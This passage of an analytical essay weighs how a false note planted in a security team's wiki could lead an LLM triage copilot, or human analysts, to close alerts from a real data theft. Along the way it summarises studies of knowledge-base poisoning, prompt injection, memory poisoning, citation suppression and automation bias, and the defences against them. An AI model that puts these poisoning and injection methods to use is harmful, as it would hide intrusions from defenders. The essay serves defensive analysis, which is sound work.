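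The design might still catch the lie. The Adversary can object that important evidence is missing, such as independent confirmation that the address belongs to the vendor, and the Judge can then order a search for it. But with GPT-4.1 the Judge never ordered a second round on any of the 1,247 alerts, so this safeguard is mostly unproven. Three of AIDA's seven misses were attack alerts whose log lines matched harmless ones except for details such as the time. The backup alert is hard to judge for the same reason.

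### False text in the documents a model retrieves

In Canale's test the false text arrived with the alert, whereas Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, put it in the store that a detection model searches. Their system classifies a network connection by retrieving the five most similar past connections, each with a label, and giving them to Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The researchers copied attack records, relabelled them as benign and added them to a store of 2,000 records. The system could then retrieve a false precedent for a new attack, much as a copilot might retrieve a wrongly closed ticket.

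Adding one or two false records did not change the system's average performance on 499 connections. The researchers credit the honest records retrieved alongside them, but the reason may simply be that one false record was never retrieved for most of those connections. An intruder needs to mislead the model about only one alert, and an average can hide that. When false records equalled 30% of the store, the system's score fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

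In a second test, the researchers attached the false text to one retrieved record to guarantee that the model would see it. The text changed the model's label in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases when four clean records accompanied the altered one, and in 35% to 55% of cases when the altered record was the only one. A plain claim that someone had verified the traffic as benign changed 0.6% of labels with the four clean records and 44.5% without them.

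The system was a poor classifier to begin with. On one test it chose the right label out of ten only 17% of the time, and ordinary machine-learning methods did far better. We can therefore infer little about a modern copilot from its exact rates. But whether the false explanation appeared alone or alongside other information made a large enough difference to take seriously. That is worrying for the backup-server example, where the planted note may appear alone.

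*TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tests an assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The attacker can edit the wiki that supplies the assistant's runbooks, which is the same access needed to plant a note. The researchers altered a runbook to recommend deleting the whole group of services where the fault had occurred. Even with their filter for such text switched off, Qwen2.5-14B read the runbook in 20 analyses and never repeated the recommendation.

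This is encouraging, but the false runbook was easy to reject. The logs showed a specific cause for each fault, and the runbook's remedy was drastic and didn't fit that cause. A planted triage note would offer an explanation that does fit the logs. The filter caught the runbook whenever it was on, but it looks for wording typical of planted instructions, and such a note doesn't need that wording.

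Park and colleagues offer the best explanation of why such results vary so much. Their agents, which were trying to exploit vulnerabilities, tended to reject a false claim when the code in front of them contradicted it. When they could check a claim only against their training knowledge, the result depended on the model, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 accepted. Both models accepted false claims they had no way to check, such as one about how an outside component behaves.

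The researchers also gave false write-ups directly to Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro when no correct write-up was available. The models accepted them in all 23 runs, which covered nine challenges. In four of the nine, the agent overlooked a real vulnerability, the nearest equivalent to closing a real alert. Because the challenges were selected, the 100% rate isn't an estimate of how often such lies work in general. But it does show that good models from three companies can all accept a plausible technical falsehood when they have nothing to compare it with.

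### Would a note on the wiki do better or worse?

A wiki note would probably fool a model more often than the text in Canale's logs did. He told the models to distrust every field, whereas a copilot's designers usually present the team's notes as knowledge to rely on. In the medical experiments described earlier, models accepted false advice far more often in hospital discharge notes than in Reddit posts. A note also has room for a full explanation where people expect one, while many of the log texts probably failed because they looked out of place. And a broad enough note can cover several alerts from the same attack, which removes the protection that kept all seven attacks from being closed in the pipeline test.

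Other differences favour the defender. Canale's attacker could see each verdict and try again, which raised its success rate against flash-lite from 22% to 56%. An intruder who can read the SOC's tickets might get similar feedback, but each revision of the note would leave another entry in the wiki's edit history. The attacker in the simulation also wrote about an attack already under way, in the same events the model was examining. A note's author has to guess what alerts will appear, and the note has no effect unless the copilot retrieves it.

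A copilot may also be less willing than an analyst to accept a harmless explanation. At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues found seven tickets that the copilot's draft verdict called "malicious" and the analyst closed as benign. Only one was a clear mistake by the copilot. In five, a detection rule had matched but the address had a clean reputation, and the copilot gave that reputation less weight than the analysts did. The analysts also had good reason to be less concerned, since the network had already blocked the traffic.

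The effect of a note also depends on the type of alert. Canale's prompt named nightly backups as an example of legitimate activity that looks suspicious, so his models might have closed the backup-server alert without any note. In that case, *b* in the formula above would be high and the note would add little. A note would have the most effect on an alert that the model normally escalates but that has a believable local explanation, such as a new remote-access tool that the IT department is supposedly testing.

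The 17% and 22% figures are therefore probably too low for a copilot that relies on its notes and can't check them elsewhere, and probably too high for one that looks up the vendor's addresses in a record the intruder can't edit. This shouldn't be hard to test directly, because Canale has published his simulator, prompts and scoring code. Someone could move the cover stories from the log fields to the background information sent with each alert, rerun the same attacks, and count how many the model misses.

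## How much do scale and speed add?

One formula combines the encounter, acceptance and catch rates. Take an alert from a real attack that the reader would have escalated if the note didn't exist. The chance that the note causes a false closure and nobody corrects it in time is:

$$P = E \times A \times (1 - C)$$

Here *E* is the encounter rate, *A* is the acceptance rate and *C* is the catch rate for mistakes that this note caused. *C* may be lower than the catch rate for ordinary mistakes, because a reviewer who looks up the address on the wiki finds the same false explanation.

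### One alert

Nobody seems to have measured all three rates for either kind of reader, so every rate in this table is invented.

| | Encounter | Acceptance | Catch | Uncorrected false closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Copilot | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.405 |

The analysts' encounter rate of 0.25 includes the nights when they remember the note without opening the wiki. The copilot's catch rate is lower on the assumption that people seldom look at alerts the copilot has closed.

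This copilot is much more sceptical than the analysts, but the note still misleads it into an uncorrected closure about 2.5 times as often. To do better than the analysts, it would have to accept the note less than about 20% of the time [0.16 / (0.9 × 0.9)]. Canale measured 17% and 22% for a single cover story, one below that threshold and one above it.

The acceptance rate at which the copilot does as well as the analysts depends on the invented rates, so the example doesn't show that the two are about equally safe. If the analysts had the note in mind for only 5% of alerts, the copilot would have to accept it less than 4% of the time to match them. If reviewers caught 60% of the copilot's mistakes instead of 10%, it could accept the note 44% of the time and still match the analysts.

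The number of alerts matters less to the comparison than it might seem, because the detection rule raises the same number whoever does the triage. In the example, if the alert fires every night for a month, analysts make about five uncorrected closures and the copilot makes 12, the same ratio as for one alert. Automatic reading does raise the encounter rate, but that rate can't go above 1. If analysts already have the note in mind a quarter of the time, a copilot can at most quadruple that.

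### Three alerts from one theft

An intruder cares less about the average number of closures than about whether any alert reaches a senior analyst. Suppose he steals data on three nights and sets off one alert each night. If the reader doesn't close an alert, it goes to a senior analyst, who discovers the theft. The intruder stays hidden only if the note causes an uncorrected closure on all three nights.

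If the three nights are independent, the chance that the theft goes unexposed on all of them is 0.16³, or about 0.004, for the analysts and 0.405³, or about 0.066, for the copilot. Even the copilot would then expose the theft about 93% of the time.

But the copilot's errors on the three nights probably won't be independent, because it receives almost the same alert each time and the search returns the same note. If the note fools it on all three nights or on none, the theft stays hidden with probability 0.405, about six times the probability with independent errors. The average number of false closures is the same in both cases, but in the all-or-none case some thefts produce three and the others none.

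There is some evidence that models are this consistent. When Canale ran his triage stage twice at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model pick the likeliest next word, the verdicts were identical on all 169 alerts. But in his tests of planted instructions, about a tenth of verdicts changed between runs. Giving the same answer to an identical alert is also the simplest form of consistency. The figure of 0.405 suits a note that covers every alert the intruder causes, but is too high for one that explains only the transfer.

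Asking the same model again is a poor way to get a second opinion, as the majority-vote design that Tsegai and colleagues tested showed.

Analysts' errors are correlated too. The same person may be on shift all three nights, and a colleague who takes over may read the first night's ticket and follow it. The Eindhoven interns shared a prejudice against one kind of alert, and any of them might have applied it on any night. It would therefore be unfair to compare a perfectly consistent copilot with perfectly independent analysts, which would make the copilot look about a hundred times worse (0.405 against 0.004).

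A rough way to allow for this is to suppose that in a share *r* of thefts the three outcomes go together, and in the rest they are independent. The chance that the theft stays hidden is then:

$$H = rP + (1 - r)P^3$$

| *r* | Analysts | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.236 |
| 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.405 |

If *r* were 0.5 for the analysts and 0.9 for the copilot, the copilot would hide the theft about 4.5 times as often. If both were perfectly consistent, the ratio would return to 2.5. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for either, but it is probably lower for a team of analysts because they know different things. For example, an analyst who attended the meeting about the new backup vendor can expose the theft on any night she works.

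### When the copilot's closures become evidence

A copilot that searches past tickets can create a write-back loop, in which a system stores its own output and later retrieves it as input. On the second night, it may retrieve the ticket it wrongly closed on the first and treat it as a precedent, although the ticket contains nothing that wasn't in the note.

The loop can raise both the encounter rate and the acceptance rate. A search may return a ticket for an alert where the note itself ranked too low, and some models give extra weight to a claim they see twice. The loop also makes the first verdict matter more than later ones. If the copilot escalates the first alert and an analyst discovers the theft, later searches can return that ticket too, and it would then protect the team.

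No published study seems to have measured this loop in a SOC. The nearest evidence comes from 2026 research on AI agents with long-term memory, which keeps information from one task for use in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a series of office, travel, banking or chat tasks and planted one instruction in something it read during the first, such as an email claiming that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. The attacker did nothing after that. The study repeated this with five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the main model.

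Four of the five systems stored at least part of the instruction in about 98% of runs. The agent then did what the attacker wanted on 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After the researchers tuned the wording to each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

When a later task retrieved the planted text, the results also included newer copies of it in 18% to 40% of cases, and in 37% to 63% with the tuned wording. The software was designed to leave retrieved memories out of what it stored after each task, so the copies came from the agent's later work or from the memory system rewriting older entries. A ticket that quotes the note would copy it more directly. The researchers suggest that repeating an instruction across several entries can make it look like an established requirement or precedent, though they didn't test that explanation separately.

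Much of the effect disappeared when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. In that test, which mixed tasks from all four areas, the agent followed the planted text on 0% to 5% of later tasks. A SOC's ticket store is also full, which should help, but most of its tickets concern other alerts and few mention the intruder's address, so they may not compete much with the false ticket.

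Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested something closer to a false ticket. In one of their six attacks, they planted a made-up record of a past task, including the approach taken and its successful outcome. They tried it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Stored the false record | 32% | 73% |
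| Record influenced a later session, once stored | 12% | 35% |
| Both steps succeeded | 4% | 26% |

The last row multiplies the first two. Both agents used the same model, so the difference probably comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. A copilot that looks up old tickets for every alert works more like HERMES. The test was partly artificial, because for email, chat and web tasks the researchers gave the agent the false record directly, labelled as untrusted outside data.

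*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests the false claims most like the backup-server note. In one scenario, an email tells a personal assistant agent that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. The colleague's address is a local fact, like the vendor's address. Across 16 scenarios, five memory designs and four models, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. Their memories covered only five simulated working days, so the planted content competed with little else.

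The least affected design was ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks and treats them as examples rather than facts. The planted content changed its behaviour 28% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. This might be a reason to show a copilot old tickets only as examples of how colleagues worked. But ExpeL was not generally safer, because in another test it followed blunt planted commands 92% of the time, far more often than the other designs.

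Torres and his co-authors also built a defence that scores each entry before storing it and checks it again before use. The strictest version cut successful attacks to below 12% on average for three of the models and to 20% for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, with little loss of usefulness. The attackers in this test didn't know about the defence or adapt to it. The scoring gives more trust to internal sources than to outside ones, which would help an intruder who writes from a colleague's account.

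In all three studies, the attacker first had to get the false text into the agent's memory. A SOC's ticket system stores every closure, so once a copilot closes an alert because of the note, that step is done. The studies don't measure how often a later copilot would follow the ticket, because none of their agents judged alerts.

### An older way to apply one belief to every alert

Security teams were automating harmless explanations long before they had copilots. A team that believes the nightly sync explanation can add an exclusion, also called a suppression rule, which stops the detection tool from raising an alert when the backup server connects to that address. The rule covers every matching connection, at any hour, without further assessment, so the encounter and acceptance rates in the formula are both 1. The catch rate is probably close to 0, because there is no alert or ticket for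 anyone to review. A false exclusion therefore does more harm per event than the copilot in the invented example.

Exclusions also tend to stay. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. They used a program to identify changes to exclusions, and found 1,642 that added exclusions and 304 that withdrew them. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions had changed, 481 ended up ignoring more activity than at the start. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after being added.

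Of the exclusions that maintainers did remove, about half were removed within six months and three-quarters within a year. Whether the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique made no detectable difference, although only 71 exclusions were on such rules. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it fires, and that an exclusion stops it firing in the situation that needs review. They say this explanation fits the data, but they did not test it.

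One of the study's examples is a rule that watches for programs loading a Windows component used to make snapshots of a disk. Ransomware loads it just before encrypting files, but backup software loads it too. Over the years maintainers added 27 exclusions to the rule, and 24 were still in force at the end of the study. One of them covers everything in the standard folder for installed programs. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace that folder with the names of the programs they actually run, but the broad exclusion had been unchanged for three and a half years.

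These results come from a shared collection of rules, and a SOC that tunes rules for its own network might review them more often. One of the researchers also checked by hand a sample of the changes that the program had flagged as exclusions, and about 83% of those he could decide did narrow the rule. A long-lasting exclusion may also be correct. The study can show that nobody revisited it, but not that the activity behind it was harmful.

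An intruder doesn't always need to write a false exclusion, because he may be able to match a true one. A program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location by choosing the right file name. Similarly, an intruder could send stolen data to a storage service that the real backup vendor also uses, so that a true note seems to explain the theft.

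Unlike an exclusion, a copilot's closure leaves a ticket with a reason. The model also still processes the alert and may flag a transfer ten times the usual size. But an exclusion covers only what its author specified, while a model may apply a note about one address to a similar-looking one.

Detection exclusions and triage notes differ in who can write them. Usually only the few people who manage the detection tool can add an exclusion, and collections like SigmaHQ record the date and author of every change. Many more people may be able to edit the wiki that holds triage notes. Connecting a copilot to that wiki gives each of them some of the influence that only people who write detection rules had before.

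### Less time for second thoughts

Speed changes how often planted notes are caught. An alert that waits in a queue for an hour may still be open when the next one arrives, and an analyst who sees a strange transfer and a strange login together may doubt the explanation for either. A copilot that judges each alert as it arrives may close the transfer alert before the login happens, and the login alert may never prompt anyone to recheck the transfer.

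But the intruder goes on copying data during the hour the alert waits in the queue, whereas a copilot that rejects the note can escalate the alert within seconds. Fast triage therefore reduces the harm from attacks the copilot recognises and increases the harm from those it closes. With the invented rates, the note misleads the copilot at first on 45% of alerts (0.9 × 0.5), so the other 55% would benefit from the speed.

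A team could keep some of the benefit by letting the copilot escalate immediately but delaying its closures for a few hours, then having it judge those alerts again along with anything that had arrived since. This wouldn't help on a night when the transfer was the only alert.

### Correcting the note and the verdicts

Once somebody discovers that the note is false, a copilot is easier to correct than a group of people. Deleting the note takes a minute, but analysts who have been closing the alert from memory for weeks may not notice that the page has changed, so somebody has to tell each of them. A copilot without its own memory uses the corrected page once it is re-indexed, provided that no old tickets repeat the false claim.

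The team can also recheck old verdicts. If the copilot's software records which passages it gave the model for each alert, an analyst can list every closure in which the false note appeared, rerun those alerts without the note, and review any verdicts that change. If the model gives identical verdicts on repeated runs, a changed verdict points to the note rather than to chance. At the 36 seconds that the IT support system typically took to comment on a ticket, rerunning a thousand closures one at a time would take ten hours, and less if several ran at once.

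There is no comparable way to rerun analysts. They may not remember which closures depended on the note, and the ticket may not record it. Many of the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study couldn't give the correct reason for a correct verdict, so their written explanations would be a poor guide to what influenced them.

The record has to come from the search software, because the model's own citations may be incomplete. *ConfusedPilot* (2024), a paper on attacks against Copilot for Microsoft 365, shows how an attacker can suppress them. The researchers added lines to a false sales report claiming that it overrode all other reports and asking the assistant not to cite it for privacy reasons. The assistant then repeated the false figures without linking to the report. If a planted triage note did the same, a team that searched only for verdicts citing the note would miss the alerts closed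 because of it.

A rerun also needs the original evidence. If the SOC keeps detailed logs for one month but discovers the note after three, the copilot can't properly re-examine the oldest alerts. Correcting the verdicts also doesn't recover stolen data. Fast repair helps only after someone finds the false note, which could take months if every related alert is closed without escalation.

### Can a false note outlast its deletion?

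Deleting the note may not immediately remove its contents from the copilot. Mandy (2024), in a summary also titled *ConfusedPilot*, wrote that the attack "can persist even after malicious content is removed", but said only that the false information may last for "a period of time". Mandy wrote the summary for Symmetry Systems, a security company whose chief executive supervised the research.

In the paper's test, the researchers put a false document in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, deleted it, and kept asking the assistant the same question until its answer changed. The assistant kept using the deleted document for only about 42 seconds on average. When they removed just the false text and left the rest of the document, the old information lasted about 74 seconds. The assistant was answering from a stored copy that the system hadn't yet updated.

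So the claim is true, but this kind of persistence lasts only about a minute. In the same experiments, a planted document took about one to seven minutes to affect the answers, so the assistant dropped false information at least as fast as it picked it up. The experiments used at most a few hundred documents on each topic, and Microsoft may have changed the product since 2024. A security copilot whose index updates once a night could keep using a deleted note until the next update, which might be long enough for one more theft in the backup example.

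Copies of a false claim can last much longer than the original. *ConfusedPilot* describes how an employee might save the assistant's false answer in a new document, which the assistant can then use after the attacker has deleted the original. The paper reports combining attacks in this way, but not how often the copies affected later answers. Employees have to create these copies themselves, whereas a copilot that writes its reasoning into tickets creates another copy each time it closes an alert because of the note.

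In the backup example, deleting the note after a month could leave thirty tickets that say the address belongs to the vendor. The copilot might retrieve five of them for the next alert, and nothing on the wiki would show where the claim came from. The team would have to correct or remove those tickets as well as the note. The same log of retrieved passages would show which tickets to check, but it would miss any that an analyst had closed from memory and explained in her own words.

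## Can human review or stricter rules make up the difference?

Human review catches only some of the attacks that a misled copilot misses. In the closest controlled experiment, when an assistant wrongly called malicious emails harmless, security analysts who saw its verdict missed 46% of them, while analysts working alone missed 17%. Rules about the notes could help more, especially a rule that a note alone is never enough to close an alert. But nobody seems to have tested such rules on planted triage notes, so the case for them is mostly theoretical.

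### What a summary does to a note

On the wiki, the backup-server note is one unsigned line. Suppose the copilot retrieves it and drafts this report: "The destination belongs to the backup vendor. The transfer began at 02:00, in line with the nightly sync. Recommend closing." The time comes from the logs and is correct, but the claim about the vendor comes only from the note. The draft presents both as results of one investigation, so an analyst who confirms the time may trust the rest.

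When she reads the draft, she is mostly deciding whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, and here it does. An analyst who opens the wiki page has to decide whether the note itself is right. Once she files the report, her name is on the claim too, and the next person who searches for the address finds a colleague's conclusion.

Analysts at the university SOC kept most of the copilot's text when they reviewed it. Banstola and colleagues compared its drafts with the reports that analysts filed and found that some or all of the text had been reused on 98 of 108 tickets. Analysts tended to keep a draft almost whole or write their own.

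The analysts were more selective about the copilot's judgment, keeping its verdict on 72 tickets and deleting its recommended action on 34. But in all seven flat disagreements described earlier, the analyst was less suspicious than the copilot, and no analyst changed a benign draft to a malicious verdict. Nobody checked the verdicts independently, so the benign drafts may all have been right. Still, a planted note produces a benign draft, and the study gives no example of an analyst catching a wrong one.

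Analysts also deleted the copilot's stated uncertainty from 26 tickets before filing them. They might delete a caveat such as "only the wiki supports this" too.

These analysts weren't careless. In the first four weeks they used the copilot on only three tickets, and one of them repeated its lookups by hand. They began to rely on it after the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, so an analyst could confirm a result without redoing the search. A screenshot of a reputation service is good evidence of what the service reported, but a screenshot of the wiki would show only that a sentence appeared there, not whether it was true.

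### What practitioners worry about

Over-reliance means accepting an automated recommendation without the checking it needs. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Each participant sketched an ideal workflow that used a language model, argued against it, and rated five risks: invented answers, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of private data, and over-reliance. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could let a real attack through.

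A few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. The researchers acknowledge that the true number may be higher, because people tend to overstate their diligence in interviews. One SOC manager described how the habit might form. People use the tool without trouble, skip a review because it's easier, and keep skipping reviews until the model is making decisions that nobody consciously handed over. Others mentioned time pressure, exhaustion, and feeling less responsible for a decision shared with a machine.

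The ranking covers only the five risks on the researchers' list. They deliberately left out attacks on the model, such as planted data, though many participants raised these anyway. The participants were all volunteers who had used language models, and most were in Western Europe. The study recorded their beliefs, not how often they make mistakes.

Somebody suggested retrieval as a remedy in almost every interview, but only one participant reported using it. Those who suggested it reasoned that a model with the right local facts makes fewer mistakes, so relying on it does less harm. For example, the manager who described the skipped reviews had a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as theft, because large encrypted transfers at night looked suspicious and the model had no information about the backup schedule. A triage note would fix that, but an intruder who could edit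 the note could also use it to hide a real theft.

Participants disagreed about the value of explanations. Many wanted the model to give its reasons and sources so that they could check them. One analyst replied that the citations aren't always reliable, and an engineer pointed out that a model can argue persuasively even when it is wrong.

Earlier research suggests that both sides are partly right. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on models that look for vulnerabilities in code, explanations can increase people's over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the backup example, opening the cited wiki page is easy, but the page agrees with the copilot. Calling the backup team would expose the lie, and the explanation doesn't make that any easier.

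The form of the explanation may also matter. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. They were right 71% of the time with a short written rationale and 78% with a counterfactual, which describes what would have changed the recommendation. Accuracy was highest, at 82%, with a bar showing the model's confidence and an optional rationale. Written rationales were the quickest to use, at 16.7 seconds an alert against 21.2, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

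The study was small, and Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, doesn't give separate results for alerts where the AI was wrong. But a counterfactual seems well suited to planted notes. If the AI writes "Without the wiki entry for this address, I would escalate," the reviewer can see that the verdict depends on one line that anybody with wiki access could have written.

### People with and without an assistant that is wrong

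Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over evidence against it. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured it in professional security analysts, using Microsoft's assistant for sorting suspicious emails that employees report. Each analyst judged 25 emails. The assistant's verdict was right for 23 of them. Bono reversed the verdicts on the other two, one malicious and one harmless, and attached a plausible explanation to each. The comparison below covers 56 analysts who saw the verdicts and explanations and 52 who worked without the assistant.

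| Email | Assistant's verdict | Analysts right, with assistant | Analysts right, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 54% | 83% |

Analysts did better with the assistant when it correctly called an email harmless and much worse when it wrongly called one harmless. Only these differences are statistically clear. A false alarm from the assistant made little difference. A planted note pushes a copilot towards wrong "harmless" verdicts, the kind of mistake that analysts followed.

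The analysts had reason to follow the assistant's verdict, because Bono had told them that 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct, and this was true of the emails they saw. The order of the emails may also have contributed. Analysts with the assistant saw the flagged emails first, so the mislabelled malicious one arrived among 19 harmless ones, while those working alone saw the emails in random order. A further group got the assistant's order without its verdicts, but Bono doesn't report how often that group missed the mislabelled email.

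Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts don't need to review emails the assistant calls harmless, because analysts mostly agree with its verdicts. Microsoft's product already closes such emails without review. Skipping review saves a lot of time, but reviewers who caught 54% of the wrong verdicts still did far better than no reviewers.

In the invented example from the last section, the copilot saw the note on 90% of alerts and believed it half the time. If reviewers caught 54% of those mistakes, the note would still cause an uncorrected false closure on about 21% of alerts (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.46), compared with 16% for analysts alone. Reviewers would have to catch about 64% to bring that down to 16%. They would probably catch fewer than 54%, because the backup alert contains nothing that contradicts the note, whereas Bono's malicious emails contained evidence of fraud that a careful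 reader could find.

Experiments outside security have found much weaker automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct first judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

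The 7% isn't directly comparable with Bono's 46%, because it would be higher if it counted only the assessments in which the AI was wrong. Part of the gap may also exist because people in both of these experiments gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas Bono's analysts saw the verdict from the start. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance.

A SOC could copy this by hiding the copilot's verdict until the analyst has recorded one. Doing so for every alert would lose much of the time the copilot saves, which Banstola and colleagues estimated at 30% to 50% for their heaviest users. It makes more sense for a few important machines, such as the backup server. Even then, an analyst who reads the wiki before deciding may accept the planted note.

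Human review also depends on how much effort it takes to correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. In a SOC, agreeing with the copilot usually takes one click, while disagreeing means writing a new report and perhaps ringing the vendor.

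### Keeping false notes out

Two-person approval can lower the encounter rate for both people and copilots by keeping planted notes off the wiki. An analyst told Thurner and colleagues that one person writes a playbook, and it becomes official only when at least two people agree to it. If triage notes followed the same rule, an intruder would need a second account or would have to fool a second person.

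The approver may not be hard to fool. If he only reads the text, he has no more to go on than any other reader. At the hypothetical 0.8 acceptance rate the last section used for analysts, he would approve four out of five false notes. Approval helps much more if he has to confirm the claim with whoever runs the backups. It must also cover edits to existing notes.

Requiring approval causes delay. If approval takes two days, the team investigates a harmless nightly alert two more times than necessary. A team that is already behind on its documentation, as the one in Illinois was, might fall further behind or go back to passing facts on by word of mouth. There are also too many comments on closed tickets for the team to realistically approve them all. A copilot that searches tickets would still read the unapproved comments, so the team would have to exclude ticket comments from its search and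 lose the honest explanations they contain.

An expiry date limits how long a false note works. Without one, notes may linger, as exclusions do, if nothing else prompts anyone to review them. But a 90-day note can still hide 90 nights of theft, and a shorter limit makes more work. If each renewal took ten minutes, a team with 300 notes would spend about half an hour a day on renewals with a 90-day limit and 100 minutes a day with a 30-day limit.

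Busy people may also renew a note without checking it, particularly when 90 closed tickets make it look well proven. Expiry helps a copilot more than it helps analysts who close the alert from memory, provided that the software removes expired notes from the index.

### Giving readers a reason to doubt

Adding an author's name and a review date takes perhaps a minute a note and affects the acceptance rate. These details help an analyst only if she looks at them, and a copilot only if its software passes them to the model. A name may even make a note written from a stolen account more likely to be accepted.

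Recording who outside the SOC confirmed the fact, and when, would be more useful. An honest note about the backup server might end with "confirmed by phone with the backup team, 3 March". That would preserve a record of the call, which is otherwise lost when the note's author leaves. An intruder can invent this line too, but any reader would then know which call to make to expose him. Unless someone makes that call occasionally, the line will mostly make false notes look more credible.

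Software can also score notes for trustworthiness. *RAG-H*, a 2026 conference paper by Ceraku, proposes this for copilots that search threat intelligence, meaning reports about attackers and their methods. The system gives each document a trust score on arrival, based on its source, format and any digital signature, and rejects the lowest-scoring ones. For each query, it shortlists relevant documents and ranks them by how much other documents support them. It also raises or lowers a source's reputation as analysts confirm or reject its reports. Before the model reads anything, fixed rules delete lines that look like hidden instructions. If the overall trust score is low or the documents contradict each other, the case goes to an analyst.

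Ceraku tested the defences on 300 reports, 90 of them poisoned, using 100 automatically generated questions and GPT-4o-mini. Each search returned five documents. Typically, about three of the five (60%) were poisoned without the defences and about two (40%) with them. That is an improvement, but two false documents can still mislead the model, and the published results don't show how often they did.

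The defended system also answered fewer questions correctly, even when no documents were poisoned. It often refused to answer or passed the question to an analyst, and the scoring counted refusals as mistakes. Ceraku sees this as a deliberate trade of coverage for safety, which is reasonable, but it gives analysts more work. The collection was small, the analysts' feedback was simulated, and the attacker didn't adapt to the defences.

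RAG-H might work less well on a SOC's own notes than on published threat reports. Several organisations may describe the same attack, so a report that no other supports is a little suspicious. But true facts about one company's backup vendor may appear in only one note, and ranking by support would push that note down along with the planted one. Closed tickets that repeat the planted note cause a worse problem, because a system that counts agreement as support could rate the note more highly every night. Analysts who approved those tickets might also appear to have confirmed the note's source. Deleting hidden instructions doesn't help, because the planted note works without them.

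### Letting a note prompt a check but never close an alert

Under this rule, a reader would use the backup-server note to decide what to check, such as whether the address is on the vendor's current list. The alert would close only if a source that wiki editors can't change confirmed the note's claim. A reader could then believe the note completely without wrongly closing the alert, so the acceptance rate would matter much less.

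This rule is easier to enforce on a copilot than on people. The software around the model can refuse to close an alert until the lookup has returned a match. Like the policy gate, this check runs outside the model, so a note that convinces the model doesn't disable it. The rule also relies on the model following a trusted record, which most models in the source-credibility experiments described earlier did when they had one. Analysts can follow the same rule, but after the tenth identical alert they will be tempted to skip the lookup, and the ticket may not show that they did.

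The main drawback is that no record can confirm some facts, such as the students' habit of setting up tunnels at the university SOC. A list of approved tunnels wouldn't help there, so about one ticket in seven (15 of 108) would still need an analyst. A note that "students do this" could prompt the copilot to gather the device's details first, which would save some time.

There is also a delay when the record is missing and the people who know are asleep, because the alert stays open until morning. A real thief gets one night's data in that time, but he might get a month's if a note could close the alert.

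Simply requiring the model to be surer before it closes an alert doesn't do the same job. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, calculate the threshold from the cost of each mistake. An alert should go to an analyst if its estimated probability of being an attack is at least

$$t = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a missed attack}}$$

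If missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A simulation applied this threshold to a public set of network data with two conventional classifiers, after correcting their probability estimates and adding a rule to escalate uncertain cases. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 9% reduced one classifier's missed attacks from 23,693 to 2,286 and raised its false alarms from 12,959 to 20,396.

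That is about one extra false alarm for every three extra attacks caught, but the ratio depends on data with many attacks. In a SOC where almost every alert is harmless, the same threshold would produce many more false alarms for each attack caught. No analysts took part, although Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a study with 40 people. A planted note also changes the estimate that the threshold is applied to. If the note lowers the model's estimate of the chance of an attack to 3%, the alert closes even under the stricter threshold.

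### Rechecking closed alerts

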